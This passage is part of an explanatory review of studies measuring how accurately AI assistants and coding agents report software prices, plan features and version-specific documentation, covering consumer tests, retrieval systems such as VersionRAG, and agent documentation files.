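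Which?, a British consumer organization, independently found an error very similar to a wrong-plan answer, although it concerned broadband. It put 40 questions to each of six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. One question was about customers' rights when their broadband is slower than promised. Some providers have signed up to a voluntary code on guaranteed speeds, which lets their customers leave without a penalty. Which? found that Google's AI Overview and Meta AI wrongly implied that this right applied to any contract. This was a single question, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

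Another question included too high an annual limit for ISAs (tax-free savings accounts), and Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all corrected it. The nine models in the test on Bangladeshi customs rules did much worse on questions with false premises, perhaps because far more people write about the ISA limit than about those rules.

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) checked car recommendations against government records and manufacturers' specifications. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus, each responded three times to 149 Reddit requests from buyers who insisted on a particular drivetrain or transmission, giving 3,129 answers. The team confirmed that the recommended car met the requirement in 356 answers and failed it in 34. Half of the failures came from Mistral-14B, a small model, and none came from GPT-5 or Claude Opus.

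Most of the other 2,739 answers were impossible to settle, partly because one car can come in several configurations. The 34 failures are about 1 percent of all the answers but 9 percent of the settled ones, so the true error rate is very uncertain. Answers about software are hard to settle for the same reason when they don't name the plan.

*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 145 difficult shopping tasks developed with the help of 35 experts. GPT-5.2 scored 17.76 percent at finding suitable products. This score doesn't measure factual accuracy, because a model can miss a suitable product without saying anything false. The team had also removed questions that most of the models answered correctly.

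A second score in *ShoppingComp*, *rationale validity*, comes closer to measuring errors in product facts. Another model judges whether the reason given for each recommended product meeting each requirement is factually correct and logical. If an assistant recommends two products for a buyer with five requirements, and eight of its ten reasons are valid, it scores 80 percent. However, the score doesn't separate false product facts from bad reasoning.

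Academic work on software prices is even scarcer. *AI-Driven Software Pricing* (Muniz et al., 2026) compared models' price estimates with suppliers' actual quotations, but estimating a reasonable price is a different task from recalling a published one.

No published test appears to cover enterprise licensing, or whether models know that an open-source license has changed. The database Redis changed its license in 2024, for example, so whether a company may sell Redis as a hosted service depends on the release. Related research deals with complying with licenses. *CodeGenLink* (2025) is a tool that looks for the likely origin and license of code written by a model, and *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) covers licensing in software built on language models. A test of changed licenses would be easy to build, because each release usually includes its license file.

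### Prices from memory

The most direct test of models' answers about software prices is Toolradar's *AI Assistants Name the Right SaaS Price Only 20% of the Time* (2026). The company runs a software directory and sells a pricing feed. Its staff chose 70 highly rated products whose cheapest paid plan cost between $3 and $100 a month, and checked each price on the seller's page within two weeks of the test. On September 1, 2026, they asked three models without web access to name each product's cheapest paid plan and its price.

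| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of prices given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 (12.9%) | 2 (2.9%) | 59 (84.3%) | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 (47.1%) | 25 (35.7%) | 12 (17.1%) | 43% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1 (1.4%) | 4 (5.7%) | 65 (92.9%) | 80% |
| All three | 43 (20.5%) | 31 (14.8%) | 136 (64.8%) | 42% |

Toolradar also reports that 42 percent of the prices the models named were wrong (31 of 74). But 58 of the 74 prices came from Claude Sonnet 5, so the figure mostly describes that model. The error rates for the other two models, 18 and 80 percent, are based on only 11 and 5 prices, which is too few to compare them.

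The model was correct in 20 percent of cases and declined to answer in most of the others. Declining is often sensible when the model has no way to look up today's price.

An earlier run on August 21 used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were right 15.2 percent of the time and declined to answer 41 percent of the time. Between the two runs, the share of given prices that were correct rose from 26 to 58 percent, and wrong prices fell from about 44 to 15 percent of all answers. Toolradar's conclusion that the newer models are more careful but no more accurate therefore seems too harsh. However, the two runs used different samples as well as different models, with 79 products in the August run and 70 in the later one.

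#### What the test counts as wrong

Claude Sonnet 5 answered $20 for ChatGPT, the price it had learned for the Plus plan. The expected answer was $8, for a cheaper plan called Go that OpenAI had since added. It was fair to mark the answer wrong, but the model may have been wrong only about which plan was cheapest, and could have correctly answered "How much is ChatGPT Plus?"

This answer is better described as outdated than as a wrong-plan answer, because Plus used to be the cheapest paid plan. Toolradar attributes the other errors to old list prices, renamed plans and middle plans that the model mistook for the cheapest. It doesn't say how many errors had each cause, so the test can't show how common wrong-plan answers are.

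The marking program accepted any dollar figure within 12 percent or $1 of the correct price, so the $1 rule was more generous for plans under about $8.33. For a $3 plan, anything from $2 to $4 counted as correct. The $1 rule made little difference overall, since the 12 percent rule alone would have accepted 42 answers instead of 43.

The tolerance is too small to cover many discounts for annual payment. Suppose a plan costs $12 a month, or $120 a year, which is $10 a month. If the answer key lists $10, the highest acceptable answer is $11.20, so an answer of $12 is marked wrong even though monthly customers pay that price. Toolradar acknowledges that some of the errors arise this way.

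Two of the eight published errors may be monthly prices marked against annual-billing prices. GPT-5.5 gave $15 for DocuSign where the answer key had $10, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave $30 for Zapier where the key had $20. Both answers were one and a half times the expected price, as they would be if the seller took a third off for paying annually. This is only a guess from the numbers, but GPT-5.5 made just two errors in the whole test, so reclassifying one as correct would halve its error count.

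The marking could also be too lenient. Any matching dollar figure counted as correct, so a model that listed the prices of three plans had three chances to include the right one.

Toolradar promises that an assistant using its feed would get the verified price for all 70 products, which is bound to be true because the answer key came from the same database. As of September 22, 2026, the company had never checked the prices of 3,334 of the 10,667 products in its full directory.

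### Questions about included features

Questions about features have received far less careful testing. The largest test is XFunnel's *Which AI engine actually knows your product features?*, from August 2025. XFunnel, which monitors what AI assistants say about its clients, asked assistants 270,907 questions about 437 companies, such as whether a company offers API access or meets SOC 2, a security standard. The assistants confirmed the feature 69 percent of the time.

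The correct answer to every question was yes, so an assistant that always said yes would have scored 100 percent, even if it would also tell a customer on Zoom's free plan that they had cloud recording. The test can only catch assistants denying a feature that exists, but models are probably more likely to confirm a feature that the customer's plan lacks. A fair test would ask about the same feature on a plan that includes it and on one that doesn't.

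The ranking also penalizes "I don't know" answers. Claude came last, with 38 percent confirmed, but it answered "I don't know" 59 percent of the time and wrongly denied a feature only 3 percent of the time. A buyer might reasonably prefer Copilot, which came first with 84 percent confirmed, but it wrongly denied a feature more often than Claude, 6 percent of the time.

ChatGPT's score without web browsing fell from 83 percent in April to 67 percent in August. XFunnel attributes the drop to outdated information, but four months seems too short to explain such a large drop in answers about features the companies already had. A change in the model or in the companies monitored could also have caused it.

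Kodec AI's press release *Study of 200+ queries shows AI platforms bypass official sources* (2025) reports that AI platforms gave incorrect prices or features for 62 percent of simulated questions from software buyers. It is hard to give this figure much weight because it combines prices with features and the company was promoting its own study.

### Why disagreement isn't the same as error

Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, tested live assistants on shopping questions in September 2026. It asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions each, and repeated the test until every question had been asked five times. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), 86 percent of the questions led to a repeatable factual conflict across 8,794 responses. The questions covered goods such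 as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen, so the results are only indirect evidence about software.

A conflict was any easily checked detail on which the answers contradicted each other. Some journalists treated the conflict rate as an error rate. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, wrote that the models were wrong 86 percent of the time. But Product.ai also checked 913 price answers, and 85 percent matched the current list price.

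These two figures are compatible. If each of eight services gave the right price 85 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all eight would be right on 0.85<sup>8</sup>, or about 27 percent, of the questions, and at least one would be wrong on the other 73 percent. Answers with several checkable details would conflict even more often. The real errors were surely not independent, and Product.ai counted only conflicts that recurred, so the calculation only illustrates how mostly accurate services can disagree on most questions.

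The reverse can happen too. If every assistant learned the same old price, they would all agree and all be wrong.

The price errors were large, with a median of $300. The News International also reports rates of "costly errors", from 14 percent for the paid version of Perplexity to 56 percent for the free version of Gemini. Claude's rate was 44 percent for the free version and 21 percent for the paid one, while Gemini's was almost the same for both. Only 15 percent of answers in the price check were wrong, so these rates must have a different basis and don't show the chance of getting a wrong price.

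A second company, BeSeenByAI, looked into why assistants disagree about software and other online services. It sells help with making websites visible to AI, so it also has an interest in the outcome. As The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) describes, the company asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity "How much does it cost?" about 136 brands whose websites showed no price. Web search was on. The assistants gave different numbers for 39.2 percent of the sites where a comparison was possible, and the researchers checked all 38 of these cases by hand:

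| Explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Prices for different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| A wrong number for the right company | 10 |
| A different company with the same name | 6 |
| Practically the same price | 4 |
| A mistake in the researchers' own data | 1 |

Only 16 of the 38 disagreements (the second and third rows) came from a clear error by an assistant. The largest group arose because the question didn't specify a plan or a billing period. This is the best available evidence that counting disagreements overstates errors about prices, though it comes from a single run on a small sample.

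The assistants stated a price in 78.5 percent of their responses about these 136 sites, even though the sites listed none. Some of those prices were probably invented, but others may have come from resellers, old pages or customers who had received a quotation, so the 78.5 percent isn't a rate of fabrication.

Recommendations show even more clearly that a mismatch isn't always an error. In Hallak and colleagues' main data, the models' choices matched a product that Reddit users had suggested only 15 to 27 percent of the time. But several cars or laptops can suit the same buyer, and the users' suggestions may be poor.

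### Where assistants find prices

Assistants with web access often take prices from third parties instead of the seller. In June 2026, Siteline, which sells analytics about visits by AI agents, had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 look up the monthly price and main features of every public plan for 100 business software products. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the agent got at least one error when trying to reach a page in 30 percent of the 534 runs. In those runs, 58 percent of the content came from third parties, compared with 12 percent in runs without errors.

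Some price pages load but look empty to an agent. The price table for Zendesk, a customer-support service, appears only after the browser runs a script, which the agent couldn't do. After a second page also failed, the agent took its information from two blog posts by other companies. For Linear, a project-management tool, the agent found four plans and their prices on the company's own page on the first attempt. The Zendesk run cost $0.51 and the Linear run cost $0.11.

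The cost of checking product details may affect how thoroughly agents check them. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment at McGill University in which eight models were less likely to pick the lowest unit price when they had vague instructions and had to pay an artificial cost to inspect product details. The researchers measured the models' choices, not whether the models stated prices correctly.

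Siteline didn't measure accuracy either. A blog post may have the right price, and an agent can misread the seller's own page. Search Engine Journal's *AI Agents Are Failing To Read B2B Pricing, Study Warns* points out that the test covers one model and one task, and that Siteline sells a tool for making websites easier for agents to use.

*Where AI agents get stuck on your site* (Siteline's founder and Indig, 2026) later found that agents could answer from the seller's own site in 79 percent of runs about prices and features, compared with 93 percent for integrations with other software and 92 percent for security. Unpublished prices explain only part of the gap, because agents cited at least one outside source in 18 percent of runs even when the seller had published a price.

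When the seller had not published a price, 45 percent of runs cited an outside source. The rest relied on the seller's site, and usually reported that the site gave no price or told buyers to contact sales. These agents seem more restrained than the assistants BeSeenByAI tested, which stated a price in more than three quarters of responses. But the two teams used different assistants, products and questions, and an agent told to research every plan may be more careful than a chatbot asked "How much does it cost?"

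### Errors with the price page in hand

A language model can still give a wrong answer when it has the seller's page. Cavero and colleagues in the Seville group tested this by running AI4Pricing2Yaml, a program that turns price pages into structured data, on 30 services and checking the results. The program opens each page in an automated browser that can run scripts, then passes the page's code to a language model with instructions to extract the plans, features, usage limits and add-ons. The test used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, so the scores aren't a guide to current models.

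| What the model extracted | Mean accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 64.3% | 61.4% | 100% |
| Features | 88.2% | 91.1% | 96.4% |
| Usage limits | 67.0% | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Add-ons | 53.5% | 63.0% | 81.0% |

*Precision* is the share of extracted items that were correct, and *recall* is the share of items on the page that the model found. The model found every plan on all 30 sites, but it also listed many plans that didn't exist. Often it mistook an add-on for a plan, or included plans for another product on the same page, as with the design tool Figma and its whiteboard product FigJam. It got the plans exactly right for 13 services, but its accuracy for Salesforce was 15.6 percent.

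It also listed add-ons for Overleaf and Clockify, though neither sold any. These mistakes can't have come from outdated training alone, since the current page was in the prompt.

The 88.2 percent average for features covers only the 15 services for which the extraction worked. The pages for the other 15 either lacked a standard table or loaded their details after a click. Counting these as complete failures would halve the average to about 44 percent. Much of that loss comes from how the program reads web pages, so a better language model alone wouldn't fix it.

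#### The nearest thing to a wrong-plan score

Cavero and colleagues checked for features that the model had assigned to too many plans, but they counted each one as half a correct extraction and half a false one. Suppose a page lists ten features, and the model gets nine right but wrongly adds the tenth, cloud recording, to the Basic plan. The model scores 9.5 out of 10, or 95 percent, even though a Basic customer who asks about cloud recording would get a wrong answer.

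The accuracy figure therefore covers features overall, but customers ask whether a particular plan includes a particular feature. The published averages don't separate features listed under the wrong plan from missing or invented ones. The team could probably re-sort its detailed results to calculate the rate of wrong-plan errors, which would be more useful to customers than another average.

The model also skipped whole rows of the feature table for Jira, a project-management tool, and found only 80 percent of the features. Its accuracy on Microsoft 365's usage limits was 12.5 percent, so an office manager who gave it the right page could still have received the wrong limit.

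The Seville group's next program, *A-MINT* (2025), adds a solver that checks the extracted plans and add-ons for contradictions, such as an add-on that requires a second add-on no plan allows. The solver can't detect an error if the extracted data consistently include cloud recording in Basic when it belongs only to Pro and Business. To find that error, a person or program has to compare the data with the page again.

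People make these mistakes too. García-Fernández, Parejo and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Analysis of Pricings in SaaS-based Information Systems*, automatically checked more than 150 price lists that the group had modeled and found errors in 35. Anyone who uses such data to grade language models should check it first.

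## Experiments that give the model current documents

Suppose an office manager asks an assistant with web access what Copilot costs on the company's Microsoft 365 plan. If the model searches, it sends a query to a search system, which has usually split its documents into short passages in advance. Many systems turn each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. They also turn the query into an embedding, then add the passages with the closest embeddings to the prompt.

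This process can fail in four places:

- The model doesn't search, and repeats the $30 add-on price that Microsoft announced in 2023.
- The search finds a page for the wrong version, plan or product, such as GitHub's Copilot.
- The search finds the 2023 announcement together with the current price page, and the model has to choose between them.
- The model receives only the current price page and still answers $30.

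A *context-memory conflict* occurs when a document in the prompt disagrees with what the model learned in training. If the current page in the prompt lists a different price but the model still answers $30, it has relied on its training instead of the page.

Researchers and software companies have tested all four failures, but mostly with code and Wikipedia facts, so the results apply only indirectly to plans and prices.

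### Agents that don't look anything up

In LibEvoBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used its search tool, though its instructions made a search unlikely. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, saw a similar problem when agents worked on whole programming tasks. In January 2026, its *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reported a test on functions that were new in Next.js 16 and missing from the models' training data.

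Vercel supplied the documentation in two ways. One was a *skill*, a package of instructions and documents that an agent can choose to open when needed. The other was `AGENTS.md`, a file in the project folder whose text goes into the prompt at every step. Vercel's file contained an index of the documentation files for the project's version of Next.js.

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
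| No documentation | 53% |
| A documentation skill | 53% |
| The skill, plus an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in `AGENTS.md` | 100% |

In 56 percent of cases, the agent never opened the skill. An explicit instruction raised its use to over 95 percent, but the wording of the instruction affected the results. In one task, the agent wrote the right page but missed a required change to a settings file when it was told to open the skill first. When it was told to explore the project first, it got both right.

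The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the index, because the `AGENTS.md` file also contained an instruction to prefer the documentation to training, and the agent still had to open the files that the index listed. The test was also small, probably with 19 tasks, since the published percentages all match fractions of 19. The difference between 79 and 100 percent would then be four tasks.

A later table, Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, covers 12 combinations of model and agent on 21 tasks, last run on March 17, 2026. All 12 did better with the documentation. Six of them were:

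| Model | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 52% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 52% |

According to a note under the table, the last column shows additional tasks that passed with documentation. If Next.js reran only the failed tasks, the column would omit any task that the documentation made worse, and some of the gain would come from a second try.

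In an independent study, *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found 3,033 occasions on which an agent read, searched or edited documentation. Only 40 of these (1.3 percent) involved an API reference. About 60 percent involved instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` or the agents' own working notes.

After a failed test, a failed build or a tool error, the agents rarely read documentation first. They did so in 5 percent of 2,034 cases. Their first step was to read the code in 31 percent and to try again in 20 percent. However, Gao and Chen could see only files in the project folder, so their counts leave out websites and descriptions inside the code. The agents may have looked things up more often than these figures suggest.

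#### When documentation makes a difference

Google tested a skill for the library that programs use to call its Gemini models. In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) gave several Gemini models 117 coding requests and counted an answer as a failure if it used one of Google's old libraries. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 28.2 to 96.6 percent with the skill, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. This is strong evidence that the skill steered models away from outdated libraries, but little evidence of whether their code worked.

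Newer training data can partly substitute for current documents. Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a summary of a Google talk, reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored over 70 percent without the skill, partly because its training data had a later cutoff, but needed the skill to reach 90 percent. The speaker also described adding links to API specifications of more than 80,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Removing the links improved or maintained the results of nearly all the models.

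Documentation helped much less in a test that didn't depend on recent changes. The Rails Foundation (2026) commissioned the consultancy Evil Martians to compare models on Ruby on Rails, another web framework. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran eight models three times each on 21 tasks. Rails had a built-in function for every task, but the task descriptions never named it. Claude Fable 5 used these functions most often, but in only 35 percent of its runs.

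Kryukov and Petrov then gave one cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the Rails guides and API documentation. It used the built-in functions more often, but its success rate barely changed. Letting it reason longer raised the rate from 73 percent to between 86 and 89 percent. The hidden tests also accepted solutions the model wrote from scratch, so it could often succeed without knowing the built-in function.

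*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small experiments. A description helped when it stated a rule missing from the code, but not when it only restated readable code. Documentation should therefore help most when the answer depends on a fact, such as a changed price, that the model can't recall, see in the project or work around.

Tests like these may be too easy for the newest models. *AI Agent Evaluations*, the results page for Nuxt, another web framework, shows that by December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon had completed every task, and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed 97 percent. But the page doesn't state whether the agents had documentation, so the scores can't show whether these models still need it.

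### Documentation servers and llms.txt files

A documentation server lets an agent search manuals while it works. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. Google offers one for Gemini, with separate tools for searching the documentation and reading whole pages.

Context7, a server made by Upstash, covers many public libraries. It turns a library's name into an identifier such as `/vercel/next.js` and returns the documentation stored under it. *Best MCP Server for Giving Coding Agents Access to Documentation*, written by a competitor, points out that Context7 updates its copies on a schedule and that their freshness varies. An agent could therefore consult the server and still get an old page.

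Upstash's published comparisons don't establish its advertised claim of "zero hallucinations". *Context7 vs Static LLM Knowledge* used 50 questions and gave the model without Context7 no internet access, so it can't show that Context7 beats an ordinary web search. *Context7 vs Claude Code's Web Search* compares the two on cost and the amount of text processed, but not on accuracy.

Context7 made answers worse in a small outside test, DZone's *Testing Context7 With ZK Documentation*, which used ten questions about ZK, a Java framework for web applications. Claude Code graded the answers against the official documentation. With Context7 available, eight of the ten answers got worse, and the total score fell from 738 to 590 out of 1,000. Ten questions are too few to judge the product, and using an AI grader adds uncertainty, but the result is a reason to check vendors' claims independently.

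A simpler approach is for a website to publish an `llms.txt` file, which is an index of its pages for language models. Next.js provides one, along with an `llms-full.txt` file containing all its documentation and a plain-text version of every documentation page. Similar files could help with pages like Zendesk's price table, which Siteline's agent couldn't read. But Gao and Chen note that the advice to publish such files rests on intuition about how agents should behave, and no independent test appears to have measured their effect on accuracy.

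Since release 16.2, Next.js has included its manual in the installed package, so the manual always matches the installed release. In 16.3, the developers removed the knowledge base from their MCP server and made the development software update `AGENTS.md` with a pointer to the manual, which gives the agent a standing reminder to look things up.

### Finding the wrong version's page

A search across the manuals for many releases can easily return a page for the wrong release. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch. Release 2.1 added a parameter called `bias` to `torch.nn.Transformer`, so the correct answer to a question about its default value in release 2.0 is that the parameter doesn't exist. But ordinary search ranked the page for 2.0 last of seven, because the later pages discuss the parameter and the version number has little effect on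 the embedding.

VersionRAG, a search system, stores each document as a sequence of versions and labels every passage with its document and version. It also stores a list of changes between each pair of consecutive versions. Some of these changes come from published changelogs. For the rest, a program compares the two texts and a language model describes the differences.

The stored changes help with facts that no single page states. For example, Python added the setting `PYTHON_PRESITE` in release 3.13. The manual for 3.13 shows that the setting exists, but only a comparison with the manual for 3.12 shows that it is new.

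When a question arrives, a language model identifies its type and picks out any document and version it mentions:

- For a question about content, such as whether a Node.js function is stable in release 15.14.0, the system searches only passages with that version label.
- For a question about which versions exist, it reads the stored sequence.
- For a question about when something changed, it looks up the stored changes.

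The current edition of the paper tests the system on 869 questions about 882 document versions from open-source software. The test used four models, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of them.

| Search system | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passage search | 40.5 | 57.6 |
| GraphRAG, which links related concepts | 24.1 | 39.0 |
| TG-RAG, which arranges facts by date | 52.1 | 34.0 |
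| VersionRAG without stored changes | 87.4 | 78.8 |
| VersionRAG | 94.4 | 84.2 |

Stuhlmann and colleagues didn't tune GraphRAG or TG-RAG for these documents, so those two scores may understate what the methods can do. TG-RAG also had trouble because it relies on dates, and version order doesn't always match date order. For example, Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day.

Most of the improvement came from the labels. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, a plain filter on document and version scored 85.5 percent, while VersionRAG without stored changes scored 86.1 percent. A company could get much of the benefit by labeling its passages by document and version and searching only those with the right labels. The stored changes mattered mainly for questions about when something changed. On questions about changes that no page states, storing the changes raised GPT-5.4 mini's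 accuracy from 59 to 86 percent.

The answer key seems good enough to support these conclusions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and answers, and two people checked a sample of 120, half about software and half about British laws. They found two wrong answers, both about software, an error rate of 3.3 percent in that half. Two more answers in the full sample were only partly correct. So few errors can't explain a lead of 27 to 54 points over ordinary search.

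The lead would probably be smaller in everyday use, though. The team gave six categories of question roughly equal weight. Four of them depend on versions, and real users may ask such questions less often.

Gaps in an archive also make changes harder to date. With only 26 percent of the versions available, VersionRAG identified the exact release in which something changed 20 percent of the time, down from 82 percent. It still identified which two remaining versions the change fell between 85 percent of the time. Price histories from the Wayback Machine have similar gaps, so a system built on them should report that a price changed between two snapshots, without giving an exact date.

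Handling subscription plans would require more labels. Stuhlmann and colleagues note that a filter can easily take an extra label, such as platform or edition, and a plan name should work the same way. Storing changes would be harder, because each new kind of label multiplies the number of comparisons. If a customer doesn't name a plan, the assistant also has to ask or look it up in the customer's account before it can filter.

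### Old and new pages in the same prompt

Web pages rarely have reliable version labels, so a search often returns old and new facts together. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the harm this causes. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and produced 96,124 questions, marking which evidence was current and which was outdated. They then tested three models on 10,000 of these questions. The prompts included the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

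Every prompt in the comparison below contained two passages. One had the current answer, and the other either had the outdated answer or was a similar passage that didn't answer the question.

| Model | Correct, with unhelpful passage | Correct, with outdated passage | Wrong, with unhelpful passage | Wrong, with outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2% | 83.0% | 4.1% | 10.1% |
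| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3% | 68.1% | 4.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.8% | 55.6% | 3.5% | 21.7% |

In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty. Several irrelevant passages did far less damage than a single outdated one. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 92.6 percent of questions correctly when given six unhelpful passages.

The order of the passages also affected accuracy, and the best order depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B got 90 percent right with the newest passage first, compared with 75 percent with the oldest first. Qwen did better with the oldest first, getting 70 percent right compared with 42 percent with the newest first.

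Ouyang and colleagues found that favoring newer pages removed outdated documents from the search results but also removed some current ones. Without this preference, the top five results contained a current document for 87 percent of questions and an outdated one for 88 percent. With it, the shares fell to 70 percent for current documents and 50 percent for outdated ones. A page's age is a poor guide to its accuracy, because a help page from two years ago may still be correct.

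These results may partly reflect context-memory conflict. The Llama models' training data ended in December 2023, before the Wikipedia edits in the test, so the outdated passage often agreed with what the models had learned. Özer and Yıldız cite earlier studies in which models tended to rely on what they had learned in training when a prompt contained evidence on both sides. A test with invented products, about which the models have no prior knowledge, would separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of conflicting passages.

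All three models in HoH are now old. The test's old and new passages were also unusually hard to tell apart, because they were versions of the same article and often differed by only a few words. Pages from across the web vary more, which could make outdated ones easier to spot, but they often lack the clear dates that HoH's prompts provided.

Özer and Yıldız tried to fix the problem by reorganizing the documents before the model answered. Their system extracts each fact with its subject and date, then gives the model only the entries that match the question. For a subscription, an entry might read "Pro plan, price, $12, from May 2026".

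With the latest Wikipedia page in the prompt, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 61 percent of the questions about particular years that it had answered wrongly from memory. It got 63 percent right with relevant passages retrieved from that page, and 83 percent with the organized facts. Of the questions it had previously answered correctly, it got 22 percent wrong with the latest page and 8 percent wrong with the organized facts.

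This approach looks promising for price histories. But the extraction step also uses a language model, and if that model assigns a feature to the wrong plan, every later answer will repeat the mistake. Gemini 1.5 Flash made this kind of error when it read real price pages.

### Ignoring or misusing the right page

*When LLMs Lag Behind*, published in April 2026, tests how well models use current information that is already in the prompt. It covers 270 changes to Python libraries since December 2023: 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 modified ones and 97 new ones. Eleven models with earlier cutoffs each had to write a short program using the updated function. Some prompts only described the change briefly, while others also included the function's full documentation.

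The study reports an *adoption rate*, which is the share of programs that GPT-5 mini judged to make at least some use of the update. It also reports an *executable rate*, which is the share of those adopting programs that ran without an error in the right release. Programs that ignored the update are excluded from the second measure because they might run well with an old function, and including them would make the rate harder to interpret.

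The executable rate covers only programs that adopted the update, so it is higher than the share of all programs that both adopted the update and ran. With only a description, the average adoption rate was 74.64 percent and the executable rate was 42.55 percent, so about 32 out of 100 programs adopted the update and ran. With full documentation, the rates rose to 92.87 and 66.36 percent, and about 62 out of 100 programs did both.

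The published averages are slightly off because they give equal weight to deprecated, modified and new functions, although only 45 of the 270 changes were deprecations. Averaging over the individual programs in the results gives 34 and 58 percent.

| What the model had | Adopted the update | Ran, among those that adopted it | Adopted it and ran, among all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 74.6% | 42.6% | 34% |
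| Description and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and self-checking | 95.1% | 73.9% | 67% |

For the last row, the models first reasoned about the change and then checked their own code. The executable rate rose by about 7.5 percentage points, which the paper reports as an 11 percent improvement relative to the earlier rate. Most of the rise came from self-checking.

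#### Why the remaining programs failed

With documentation, reasoning and self-checking, 976 of the 2,970 programs still failed. In 195 cases, the model didn't adopt the update. In about 407, it used the function incorrectly, for example by passing the wrong parameters. The other 374 or so had errors unrelated to the update, such as mistakes in Python syntax. GPT-5 mini sorted the failures into these groups and agreed with human reviewers in 45 of 50 cases.

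Models in the best setup ignored the update in only about 7 percent of all programs and misused it in another 14 percent. Better search can't fix either problem, because the correct documentation was already in the prompt.

Code that ignores an update can still work. In one example, GPT-4o mini was prompted to use `numpy.unique_values`, a function new in NumPy 2.0, but it used the older `numpy.unique` and gave the name `unique_values` to a variable. This failed the task, but `numpy.unique` still exists in NumPy 2.0, so a user who only wanted a list of distinct values would have got one.

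Models had the most trouble with modified functions. With documentation, 58 percent of the programs that adopted such a change ran, compared with 77 percent for deprecated functions and 64 percent for new ones. As with changed functions in Rust, the old call can still look right, because often only one parameter is different. For modified functions, full documentation even lowered the executable rate of some models, from 42 to 14 percent for CodeLlama 13B and from 78 to 70 percent for GPT-4o mini.

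The study can't show how many of these failures come from context-memory conflict, because it has no comparison group of equally complex functions that hadn't changed. A new function usually contradicts nothing the model has learned, so failures with it may simply reflect weak reading or programming.

Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KCoEvo*, found a similar gap between choosing the right function and using it correctly. Their system maps how functions change between releases and gives the model a path from the old function to its replacement. When code moved between two minor releases, the path raised the share of DeepSeek-V3's answers with a matching function call from 18 to 93 percent. But only 54 percent passed a stricter check that also covered details such as the number of arguments. Because the path largely identifies the function to use, the improvement in matching is less surprising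 than the remaining errors.

The open models in *When LLMs Lag Behind* had at most 34 billion parameters, and the training data for every model in the study ended by late 2023. Newer models seem to follow documentation much better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed all 21 Next.js tasks when given the documentation. But those tasks came from the framework's developers, and they involved many new functions and few of the subtle parameter changes that caused the older models the most trouble. The 67 percent figure shouldn't be applied to models from late 2026, but nobody appears to have repeated the study with them.

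### What better retrieval can fix

The easiest failure to prevent is the model answering without searching. A developer can put the documentation in the project with a standing instruction for the model to read it, and a company can make its support assistant search before every answer about prices. Most of the evidence that this helps comes from vendors, but they report large improvements across many models, and the method is easy to try.

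Version labels can prevent most searches from returning the wrong release, as long as the system knows which release the user has. A coding agent can read this from `requirements.txt`. General assistants often have no similar source for a customer's plan or region, so they may still find an accurate page about the wrong plan.

Conflicting pages are easier to handle in a company's own documentation, where someone can label or remove old versions. On the open web, favoring recent pages reduces the problem but also hides some correct pages. Assistants that search the web will still retrieve old prices alongside new ones, so it will still matter how well the model chooses between them.

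Retrieval can't ensure that a model understands or follows the page it receives. For code, running the program catches many of these errors, and having the model check its own work catches some more. A wrong price produces no error message, so the assistant has to compare its answer with the page again or show the customer the exact line it used.

To test directly for this failure with prices, researchers could save a real price page, change the Pro plan from $12 to $17, give the page to a model and ask what Pro costs. If the model answered $12, it would have relied on its memory instead of the page. Comparing real products with invented ones would show how much of the error came from context-memory conflict and how much from misreading.

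## Experiments that retrain or edit the model

If a model keeps answering $12 after reading a page that lists the price as $17, developers may be able to fix this by changing what it has learned. They can continue training it on newer text, which gradually adjusts many of its weights. Or they can *edit* it, which means changing the weights to replace a chosen fact while leaving everything else alone.

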